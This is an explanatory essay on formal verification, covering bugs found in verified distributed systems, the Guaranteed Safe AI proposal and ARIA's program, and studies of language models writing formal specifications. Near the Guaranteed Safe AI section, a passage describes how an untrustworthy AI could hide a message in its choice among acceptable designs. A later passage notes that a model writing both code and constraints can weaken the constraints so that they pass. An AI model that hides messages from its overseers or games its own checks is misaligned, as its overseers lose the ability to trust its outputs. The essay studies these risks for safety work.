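*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an error in the system model of Verdi, a server program with a machine-checked proof. The proof assumed that the code receiving messages would pass on each client's request whole. But that code called an operating-system function only once, and the function sometimes returns only part of a request. When this happened, the server tried to interpret the fragment and crashed.

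The algorithm in Chapar, another system in their study, assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Chapar stores data on several servers and is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose one client stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network delivers the "NA" update again, the server reapplies it, and a third client can then read "Reply" but find "NA" where "Request" should be. When a message was lost, clients of the server that missed it never saw the update, and sometimes missed later ones too. The network broke the assumption by itself, unlike in the maze example, where the robot's own actions did so.

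The last gap is that the system model may have no terms for something that matters. The model of the pedestrian crossing contains only lights, queues and times, so a crossing that beeps when the light turns green has the same description as a silent one, although a blind pedestrian may be able to use only the one that beeps. If an acceptable run and an unacceptable run have the same description, no constraint written in the model's terms can allow one and rule out the other. Adding constraints or timing the lights more precisely won't help until somebody notices that sound matters and adds it to the model.

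### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca and colleagues examined Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet by reading the code and testing the programs with faulty networks and file systems. All three were research prototypes, with 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code each. The researchers found 16 bugs.

| System | In the specification | In the verification tools | In the code connecting the verified part to the outside |
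|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code count against premise 4. One let a client hide a second command inside the name of the item it requested, and the server then returned wrong values to later requests. Two of the three tool bugs could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs, which counts against premise 1. IronFleet's specification also did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a correct proof would not have guaranteed that property to users.

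None of the 16 bugs were in the protocols that the proofs covered, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so this is strong evidence that verification works on the part it covers, at least for these three systems. The faulty interface components were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the unverified code that the proofs depend on, so engineers know where to test. The researchers also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though they designed it after finding them.

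Later evidence is less systematic. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether building systems with machine-checked proofs is practical. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. Raft has a formal specification in TLA+, but a person or an AI still has to turn it into code and fill in what it omits. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the 2017 study.

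### Conservative system models

Designers can protect themselves by making the system model allow more than they expect to happen. A model of a network that may lose, repeat or reorder messages also covers networks that do none of these things. If Chapar's developers had used such a model, their proof would have failed and exposed the problem. A system model that allows everything the real system and its environment can do, and usually more, is called a *sound over-approximation*.

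More cautious assumptions about delays reduce the number of crossings a design can guarantee. The guarantee of 520 crossings an hour assumed that people and vehicles start moving 4 seconds after the light turns green. If the engineer allows for any delay up to 10 seconds, the lowest $J$ falls to 400, below the required 500. Raising the minimum green from 30 to 37 seconds brings it back to 501. But if the engineer allows for delays of up to 60 seconds, no design can guarantee a single crossing, because the limit on how long a light can stay red also prevents any green from lasting longer than 60 seconds.

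Over-approximation also works only for constraints that must hold in every run. The requirement "The car can reach a state in which it drives with the owner inside" is true of the model if one such run exists, but that run may be among the extra ones that the real car cannot perform. Designers use requirements like this to rule out vacuous passes, so they should also test them on the real system.

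### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of the argument applies it to AI systems acting in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give such systems quantitative safety guarantees, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

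The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the AI system meets the specification for every input. A weaker form is an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an even weaker one is an estimate of that bound that converges with more computation. Developers who are unsure which world model or specification is right can use a set of candidates, or a probability distribution over them, instead of choosing one.

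They argue that testing cannot replace this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests also assume that conditions stay the same. They say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. (The inference is optimistic even if drivers don't change, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.) They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

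The definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification, with conservative over-approximation where feasible. A world model that met this requirement would close the gaps of wrong behavior and wrong assumptions. But the verifier does not establish that the world model meets it, so the developers have to establish Premise 4 by other means, such as experiments. The requirement also covers only *relevant* effects, so the world model may leave out anything the specification doesn't mention, and the vocabulary can still be too small.

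### ARIA's program in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024, led by the paper's first author. The original aim was to show that AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs before they take effect.

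The program has since narrowed its applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the director explains that the program canceled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for formal modeling and proof. The director's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

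According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical processes, but the projects already under way will finish. One of them produced mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The first director is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, leads the program.

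In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The thesis still lists energy grids, transport and medical devices as later applications, but the program ends in late 2027. ARIA cites urgency and the pace of AI progress as its reasons, not doubts about world models. But premise 4 is easiest to satisfy in cybersecurity, because code already has a formal meaning and the verifier can work on it directly. The results will therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate world model of a hospital.

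### Can a world model be good enough?

Critics doubt that proofs can reach far beyond software. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal checker on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The checker searched every state of the design for errors, but it could not prove anything about the descent or about a short circuit. Biology is harder, because predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people might require a world model to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell.

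Supporters reply that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. It can put a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. They suggest that to show a virus cannot infect humans, it would be enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is an acceptable error if safety comes first.

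This answers the demand for exactness. But in the virus example, showing that DNA "cannot enter a cell as a virus" does not show that it "cannot harm anyone", because somebody could insert the same DNA into cells with gene-editing tools. The check would be conservative about viral entry but would not cover other routes. The main dispute is whether useful over-approximations exist for complex systems, and only worked examples can settle it.

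AI systems may help to write world models, but a model that predicts well is not automatically suitable for a safety argument. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that developers build the neural networks now called "world models" to predict what happens next. Such a network may learn that collisions are more common in fog. A safety argument must specify how the risk changes when visibility falls or a sensor degrades, and under which conditions the car's guarantee stops applying. Predictive models often leave those conditions out.

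The thesis by Ammann adds a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the two don't match, a simpler backup controller can take over. The proof covers the main controller, monitor and backup together.

A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. One critic's objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary overlooks this condition. The monitor can catch wrong behavior and wrong assumptions if they affect something it measures early enough for the backup to act. It cannot detect that the world model omits a relevant quantity, because it compares only the quantities the model contains.

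The thesis also concedes the critics' point that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the machine in front of them. Ammann lists relevant techniques from cryptography and supply-chain security, and says that adapting them requires further work.

### Specifying harm to people

The hardest objection concerns the specification as much as the world model. It is unclear how anyone could write a constraint that forbids an AI system to exploit human psychology. The constraint would need terms for what people believe and want, and a formal distinction between informing them and manipulating them. The world model would also have to describe how people respond to messages. A conservative model might allow any person to respond to any message in any way, but then no message would pass the check, just as no crossing design passed when delays could last 60 seconds.

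Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general. They point to theoretical proposals, definitions of harm for particular settings, and using several specifications at once. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the system doing nothing. That works for a power grid, where engineers can define a blackout, but for a conversation "harmful" would still have to be defined.

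Supporters mostly answer by recommending the approach only for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains. They exclude chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. This limit is reasonable, but it rules out ChatGPT, which the 2024 paper uses to show that testing fails, and so weakens the case for the approach as a general answer to AI risk.

They also propose to keep people from dealing directly with an AI system that might manipulate them. The system would receive a formal problem and return a solution with two proofs, one that the solution is correct and one that it is the only correct solution. It could then convey at most one bit of its own choosing, by answering or declining to answer. The idea is sound for problems with a unique answer, but most design tasks have many. If 1,024 system models meet the constraints, the choice among them can carry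 10 bits, and a larger set can carry a longer message. Even if every permitted design is good enough, an untrustworthy AI could use its choice of design to send a hidden message. Supporters suggest limiting the information this choice can carry when requiring a unique solution is too strict.

### Lee on certainty and learning

The computer scientist Edward Lee writes in *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024) that theorem provers and model checkers "can only provide confidence in a model, not in a system". This is premise 4, and it is correct. Lee goes further and argues that certainty and intelligence exclude each other, because intelligence requires adapting to new circumstances and certainty prevents learning.

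The argument uses Bayes' rule. Let $S$ be a statement such as "the car will stay in the lane", and let $O$ be an observation of the car. Then

$$P(S \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(O)}.$$

If $P(S) = 1$, then $P(O \mid S) = P(O)$, so $P(S \mid O) = 1$ for any observation $O$. If $P(S) = 0$, then $P(S \mid O) = 0$. Someone certain about $S$ therefore learns nothing about $S$ from any observation. A related talk abstract on ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2024) page calls this step rather trivial and concludes that the certainty of logic and mathematics cannot be about intelligent systems.

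The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Being certain about one statement prevents learning about that statement, but not about others. And a proof justifies certainty only that $S$ is true if a condition $A$ holds, namely that the system model and its assumptions are right. Suppose an engineer gives $A$ a probability of 95% and thinks the car would stay in its lane half the time if $A$ were false. Then $P(S)$ is 97.5%. Now a sensor reports something that is ten times as likely when $A$ is false, and that bears on $S$ only through $A$. The probability of $A$ drops to about 66%, and $P(S)$ to about 83%. The engineer has learned from the sensor without doubting the proof. Lee's calculation is still a sound warning against setting $P(S)$ to 1 because of the proof and ignoring the sensor.

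The designers' certainty also doesn't stop the system itself from learning. SEVerA's training changed the parameters of neural networks, and the proof held for every value those parameters could take. Lee's own suggestions include a similar arrangement called "envelope protection", which limits an AI system's actions as some aircraft limit a pilot's. The AI system can adapt freely within those limits, but engineers still have to use a model of the aircraft or the road to decide which limits are safe.

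## Whether language models can write faithful constraints

Someone has to choose the constraints, but few people can write them in a formal language. A language model can translate a plain-language request into constraints as readily as it can draft a system model. If those constraints were faithful, meaning they permitted exactly what the user wanted, premise 3 would hold and the designers would have nothing left to specify.

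### Measuring faithfulness

No tool can compare a constraint with an informal request, but it can try the constraint on examples that people have already judged. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, use three scores for a contract with precondition $P(x)$ and postcondition $Q(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ an output:

- $R_+$ is the share of known correct pairs $(x,y)$ that satisfy $Q$. A low value means that the postcondition is too strong.
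- $R_-$ is the share of known wrong pairs that violate $Q$. A low value means that it is too weak.
- $R_{\text{req}}$ is the share of inputs the program must handle that satisfy $P$.

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and a language model writes this contract in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
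```

The postcondition requires the output to be in order, but not to contain the same numbers as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. For the input [3, 1, 2], the contract accepts the right output, [1, 2, 3], so $R_+ = 1$. $R_-$ depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. If the tester tries the other five orderings of 1, 2 and 3, the contract rejects them all and $R_- = 1$. Adding or subtracting 1 in a single place of the right output gives six other wrong outputs, such as [1, 2, 4]. The contract accepts all six because they are in order, so on these $R_- = 0$.

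Adding the line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` requires every number to occur as often in the output as in the input, and the contract then rejects all eleven wrong outputs. A contract that is too strict is just as easy to miss. If the language model had written `<` in place of `<=`, the contract would permit no output for [2, 1, 2], but tests with three different numbers would never expose this.

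In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls accepting correct behavior "soundness" and rejecting wrong behavior "completeness", and warns that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. Wrong outputs can also come from a program with a deliberate fault, much as Dolog and colleagues tested properties on broken system models. The choice of fault still matters. Reversing a comparison in a sorting program, for example, puts the right numbers in the wrong order, so it would not reveal the missing line.

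The third score can detect a fault that the other two cannot. Nair and colleagues wrote several contracts by hand for the request "given $x$, return any whole number greater than $x$" and scored them on a few examples.

| Precondition | Postcondition | $R_+$ | $R_-$ | $R_{\text{req}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true | $y \ge x$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| true | $y = x + 1$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
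| $x > 0$ | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| false | $y > x$ | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No input satisfies the precondition in the last row, so every program vacuously meets that contract, even though its postcondition is perfect. The contract with $y = x + 1$ is stricter than the request, but any program that meets it gives the user a correct answer.

### Test results and what limits them

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. Each model received a problem's description and a correct program, and wrote a specification for the proof assistant Rocq. For each problem, the researchers had about 756 correct input-output pairs and 10 wrong ones from programs with small faults, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove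 in Rocq that each specification accepted the correct pairs.

The specifications Gemini wrote passed on 28% of the problems, compared with about 15% each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4% for GPT-4o, 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Many specifications, including 36 of Gemini's and 151 of DeepSeek's, were not valid Rocq and so failed before their meaning could be tested.

Specifications written by experts did hardly better than these low rates. Yang and colleagues wrote and reviewed one for every problem, and Gemini proved all the correct pairs for only 50 of them, compared with 46 of its own. A finished proof shows that the specification accepts the pair, but a failed attempt may mean either that the specification is wrong or that Gemini couldn't find the proof. The 28% is therefore a lower limit on the share of specifications that accept the correct pairs.

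None of the 107 specifications that accepted every correct pair was shown to accept a wrong one. The test was lenient, because a specification failed only if Gemini proved that it accepted a wrong pair, and Gemini didn't attempt a proof when it judged that the specification rejected the pair. Weak constraints were common when Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked language models to insert checks at points inside a program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open language model, scored 0.63 for checks that hold on correct runs and only 0.26 for checks that fail on faulty ones. A check that a list's length is at least zero, for example, is useless because it always holds.

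Nair and colleagues tested a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 350 tasks for the proof assistant Lean, using a plain prompt and three pipelines adapted from earlier research. On the 189 tasks from a benchmark called VERINA, between 85% and 96% of attempts produced valid Lean. The best pipeline's contracts passed every behavioral test on 95 tasks. It is unclear how many of the rest were wrong, because 357 of the 469 failures across the four set-ups came with errors in the evaluation software. One contract, for sorting a list and removing its duplicates, required strict order, no repeats and the same members as the input, as the task asked. It scored zero for both accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, because Lean had no mechanical way to evaluate it.

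Comparing a contract with a reference specification can also mislead, because the reference may be too weak. For the area of a triangle, GPT-5.6 correctly required the result to equal half the base times the height. The benchmark's reference constrains the result only when the base is 0, so it accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

### Contracts that copy a program's mistakes

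In those tests the language model saw either a correct program or none, but in practice it may be asked to specify code that contains a bug. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models programming-contest problems, each with a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. People had written all 1,403 programs, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The language models wrote contracts with their reasoning modes switched off, and the verifier Frama-C checked each program against its contract. If the contract is faithful, a faulty program should fail this check.

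| Language model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Share of passing programs that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |

The last column depends on the mix of programs, which had nearly two faulty ones for every correct one. Even so, people don't expect formal verification to produce a worthless proof in a fifth of cases.

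Some of the faulty programs passed because the contract was too weak to expose the bug. More often, the contract was "misled", meaning it described what the program did instead of what the problem asked for. Misled contracts account for 27 of the 33 faulty programs that passed with GPT-5.5, and just over half of those that passed with each of the other two models.

Wang and colleagues classified about a quarter of the faulty programs as having a faithful contract, whichever language model wrote it. That share is probably too low for GPT-5.5, because the classification relied on running test cases and left 303 of the model's 727 valid contracts unclassified, many because they were too complex. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 contracts faithful, while the automatic method found 7.

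One problem shows how copying the code makes a contract easier to prove. It defines a rhombus of order $n$ as the rhombus of order $n-1$ plus all the cells next to it, and asks for the number of cells. The program correctly returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it was also given the problem, it defined the number recursively, as the problem does, and Frama-C failed because the proof needs induction. The copied contract would have passed even if the program's formula had been wrong. Across the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's contracts passed 37% of the time when it was given only the code and 25% when it was also given the problem, so a developer who chose the method with the higher pass rate would choose the one that ignores the request.

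Repairs can also make a contract match faulty code, because Frama-C reports that the program and the contract disagree but not which of them is wrong. In one method, the language model first wrote a contract from the problem alone, then revised it for up to three rounds using Frama-C's messages. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, the revisions increased the number of faulty programs with a faithful contract. For GPT-5.5, the number peaked after the first round, then fell to 251, below the 256 before any revision.

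An informal method separated correct programs from faulty ones better than the contracts did. HoarePrompt has a language model describe the program's state at successive points in plain language and then judge whether the program meets the problem's requirements. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 with this method accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. About one in nine accepted programs was faulty. The contracts accepted only 3.7% of the faulty programs, but they also rejected three quarters of the correct ones.

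### Checking one requirement at a time

In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better contracts by changing the procedure. Their tool, VeriSpecGen, has a language model split the request into small requirements and write tests for each, including inputs and outputs that the contract should reject. Lean checks the contract against the tests, and a language model decides the cases that Lean can't settle. VeriSpecGen records which requirement each test belongs to, so when a test fails, the language model revises only the clauses for that requirement.

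Their example is a function that returns the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for breaking ties. In [1, 2], both numbers occur once, so the rule selects 1. If the contract also accepts 2, the test fails and shows that the error is in the tie-breaking clause, so only that clause changes. Once all the tests pass, the language model writes new ones designed to expose flaws in the contract.

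The table gives the percentage of VERINA tasks on which the contract passed the benchmark's tests, which the tool could not access. Every method except the first allowed up to 25 revisions.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revisions guided by the language model's own judgment | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revisions guided by tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
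| VeriSpecGen without the tests designed to break the contract | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

The weaker language model did worse overall when it revised without knowing which requirement had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with every method, and its final score is the best evidence in these studies that language models can write faithful contracts. However, the score covers only small, self-contained functions, and a finite set of tests may miss a weak contract.

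Ye and colleagues also used records of VeriSpecGen's work to train two smaller language models. One model's one-attempt score rose from 14.7% to 30.3%, and the other's rose from 29.4% to 47.6%. Training on the finished contracts alone lowered the first model's score to 9.5% and barely changed the second's, so the gains apparently came from the intermediate steps.

### Proving that the program and the specification match

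Tests sample a contract's behavior, but a verifier can sometimes prove that a contract leaves nothing open. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, have the language model write both a program $f$ and its contract, and use Dafny to prove that for every input $x$ satisfying $P$,

$$Q(x, f(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall y\;\big(Q(x,y) \rightarrow y = f(x)\big).$$

The first condition is ordinary verification, and the added one is that no other output satisfies the postcondition.

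For a program that returns the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$, a weak contract might require only that the result is at least $a$, which the program satisfies. To test the added condition, Dafny takes an arbitrary number that is at least $a$ and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. The proof fails because any number larger than the output also meets the contract. The sorting contract would satisfy the condition, because a list of numbers has only one sorted version, but without its second line it would fail in the same way.

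When this check succeeds, every program that meets the contract must return the same outputs as the one already written, so the language model can't have left a gap in the postcondition. Existing collections contain many such gaps. Only 76%, 61% and 43% of the entries in three earlier Dafny benchmarks passed, though the designers of the last one never meant its specifications to be complete. However, the check also rejects any contract that deliberately allows more than one output. "Return any number greater than $x$" fails however well it is written, and so would Morgan's square root, which may have either sign.

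The language models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, rarely produced matching pairs. On new problems that Claude composed from lists of programming topics, GPT-5 had the highest rate, 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Even the matching pairs often solved a simplified version of the problem.

One program-contract pair shows that a proof cannot detect an error shared by the program and its contract. A chess organizer wants to know how many ways $N$ players can be arranged in a knockout bracket. The program returns $2^{N-1}$ and the contract requires the same value, but this is the number of ways the $N-1$ games can turn out once the bracket is fixed. For four players it gives 8, whereas there are 24 ways to put them in four places, or 3 if all that matters is who can meet whom in each round.

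Zeng and colleagues try to catch such cases by having a second language model translate the contract back into plain language and a third compare the translation with the request. The translation of the bracket contract clearly described a count of outcomes, so an attentive reader would have noticed the mistake. The third model gave the translation a very low score, but the explanation printed with the score is about a different problem, involving ski resorts, so the score is poor evidence that the model identified the mistake.

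### One language model on both sides of the check

The problem in the bracket example is general. A check compares a candidate with its constraints, so it cannot reveal a misreading of the request that affects both.

Suppose a language model misreads one request in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes. If a second author writes the constraints and independently misreads one request in ten, both read the request correctly 81% of the time and both misread it 1% of the time. Even if they make the same mistake whenever both misread a request, only 1 in 82 accepted candidates is wrong. If the language model instead uses the same reading for the candidate and the constraints, every candidate passes and one in ten is wrong, the same as without a check. The check would still catch programming errors, but a proof would be no evidence that the language model had understood the request. Training that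 rewards passing makes this worse, since a language model that writes both the candidate and the constraints can weaken the constraints to pass.

Writing the contract separately helps with part of this. Zeng and colleagues describe a program that checks a visitor's path through a museum and returns one of four messages. When Claude wrote the program and contract together, the contract required only that the result be one of the four messages. When Claude wrote the contract first, from the request, the contract specified when each message applies. This order also prevents the contract from copying a bug in the code. It doesn't help if the language model misinterprets the request the same way both times.

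Tests also don't help if they come from the same source. The bracket program passed 85% of the tests a language model had written for the problem. VeriSpecGen labels its tests by running a program that a language model wrote, so if that program breaks ties the wrong way, the repairs will push the contract toward the wrong rule. The 86.6% is trustworthy because VERINA's tests came from outside the loop, but someone with a new request has no such tests. Using different language models for the two sides gives some protection, but not much when the models tend to make the same mistake. All six models that Councilman and colleagues asked to copy a file chose the same wrong direction.

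### The case for intent formalization

Lahiri is aware of this problem but remains optimistic. He argues that translating informal intent into checkable specifications, which he calls intent formalization, matters more for reliable software than better code generation. People increasingly accept AI-written code without reading it, so a short specification may be the only thing they review.

On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. These constraints were far from sufficient, but a developer looking for bugs doesn't need a sufficient set, because each correct constraint can catch some faults even if others are missing.

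More capable models have also written better constraints. Lahiri reports that GPT-4's postconditions were substantially better than GPT-3.5's at both accepting correct behavior and rejecting wrong behavior. Newer studies mostly agree. With one attempt per task, scores on VERINA ranged from 15.8% for a small Qwen model to 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.5's constraints let through fewer than half as many faulty programs as GPT-5.4-mini's. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger ones have since been released, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

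The approach can work from end to end when a detailed written standard exists. The 3DGen system turned the documents that define 20 network formats into formal descriptions, and a verified compiler then used these to produce programs that read the formats. Most requests are much shorter and can leave the user's intent unclear. For example, "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and even a more capable model can't recover a choice the user never expressed. Lahiri accepts this and says that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right.

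He therefore argues that researchers need better automatic measures of specifications, including specifications whose logic is too rich to run on examples. They need to move from small functions to real systems, where it isn't obvious what a postcondition for an asynchronous event handler would be. Specifications must cover changes to existing code, which make up most of a programmer's work, and fit into the tools programmers already use. He also wants researchers to work out how to present formal statements to users and which questions are worth users' time.

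Lahiri prefers to choose questions by generating several candidate programs and asking the user about inputs on which their outputs differ. This uses the user's attention well when the candidates reflect different readings. If every candidate shares the same misreading, as with the copied file, their outputs match and the user is never asked about it.

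## How people refine specifications, and how well they do it

No tool can recover a choice that the user never expressed, but it can prompt the user to state it. Specification refinement means changing the constraints after a person has seen what they permit or forbid. Whether this produces a sufficient set of constraints depends on how much the person's answers can settle and how often they are right.

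### Changing the constraints instead of the candidate

A generate, check and repair loop keeps the constraints fixed and changes the candidate until it passes. A refinement loop changes the constraints:

1. The tool shows the person a candidate that passes, or a single behavior that some passing candidates allow and others don't.
2. The person says whether it is acceptable.
3. If the person rejects something the constraints permit, the person or the tool adds a constraint. If the person accepts something the constraints forbid, somebody loosens one.
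4. The checker tests the candidates again, this time against the new constraints.

The engineer working on the pedestrian crossing refined the specification by adding a minimum green time after a design swapped the lights every second. That design had passed the formal checks, so a repair loop would have returned it as finished.

When a design fails a check, a person has to decide whether to change the design or the rule. The design with 60 seconds of green for pedestrians and 120 for vehicles breaks the rule that no light stays red for more than 60 seconds, so a repair loop would shorten its green times. But this design outperforms every design that obeys the rule, so an engineer might prefer to relax the rule.

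### What yes-or-no answers can settle

Suppose that $N$ designs pass the check, that no two behave alike, and that the user wants exactly one of them. A series of $k$ yes-or-no answers can turn out in at most $2^k$ ways, so telling all the designs apart requires

$$2^k \ge N, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge \log_2 N.$$

Nine yes-or-no answers cannot always identify one design among 1,000, because they can distinguish at most $2^9 = 512$. Ten are enough only if every question splits the remaining designs roughly in half. If each question singles out one design, the user may have to answer 999 of them.

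But users rarely need one particular design, so refinement can stop once every remaining design is acceptable. If the 1,000 designs fall into eight groups and any design in the right group is acceptable, three answers may be enough.

This arithmetic assumes that the answers are correct. A user who answers each question correctly 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake, and a single mistake can discard the design the user wanted. Asking each question several times helps against slips of attention, but not against a misunderstanding that produces the same wrong answer each time.

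If there is no limit on the possible behaviors, no finite number of examples is enough to determine the intended program. Suppose a user wants a program that doubles any whole number. For every number $n$, there is a faulty program that doubles everything except $n$. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many of these faulty programs still fit. If we assume that the program computes $ax + b$ for some fixed $a$ and $b$, two different examples determine it, but that assumption needs its own justification.

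For the same reason, a user who has run out of objections has not shown that the constraints are sufficient. The tool may never have displayed a bad draft, or the user may have seen one and missed the fault. Suppose 5% of passing drafts are bad and the user looks at 59 passing drafts chosen at random. A user who spots every bad draft finishes without an objection just under 5% of the time, while one who overlooks half of them does so 22% of the time.

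### Questions about tests

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, tries to ask questions that split the candidates evenly. A language model writes several programs and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every program. For a test $t$, let $G_t^+$ be the set of programs that pass it and $G_t^-$ the set that fail. TiCoder asks first about the test with the highest score

$$\frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}.$$

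A test scores 1 if it divides the programs in half and 0 if they all give the same result, in which case the user's answer would not narrow the choice. The user replies that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the program need not handle that input. After a pass or fail answer, the tool discards the programs that contradict it. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for the elements that two lists share and rejects a test whose expected output contains a duplicate. That answer removes every program that keeps duplicates.

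Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each programmer did three short Python tasks, with a different assistant for each. Every task came with five prewritten programs, and the programmer had to find the one correct program. One assistant displayed all five. The other two first asked the programmer about two tests, then displayed only the programs that agreed with the answers.

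| What the programmer did first | Average correctness | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 328 s | 45 |
| Said whether each test should pass | 0.84 | 284 s | 28 |
| Supplied the output for each test | 0.64 | 254 s | 30 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant, but the one from 0.40 to 0.64 is not. Some of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose between, but much too little to explain the whole result. A random guess is right 20% of the time among five programs and 25% to 33% of the time among the three or four that usually remained. However, the researchers chose tests that were sure to eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, so the study doesn't show how useful questions chosen by a language model would be.

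Supplying an output gives the tool more information than a yes or no, but people made more mistakes doing it. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some people might have agreed with that too. Since a wrong answer eliminates every correct program, they recommend letting users skip a question.

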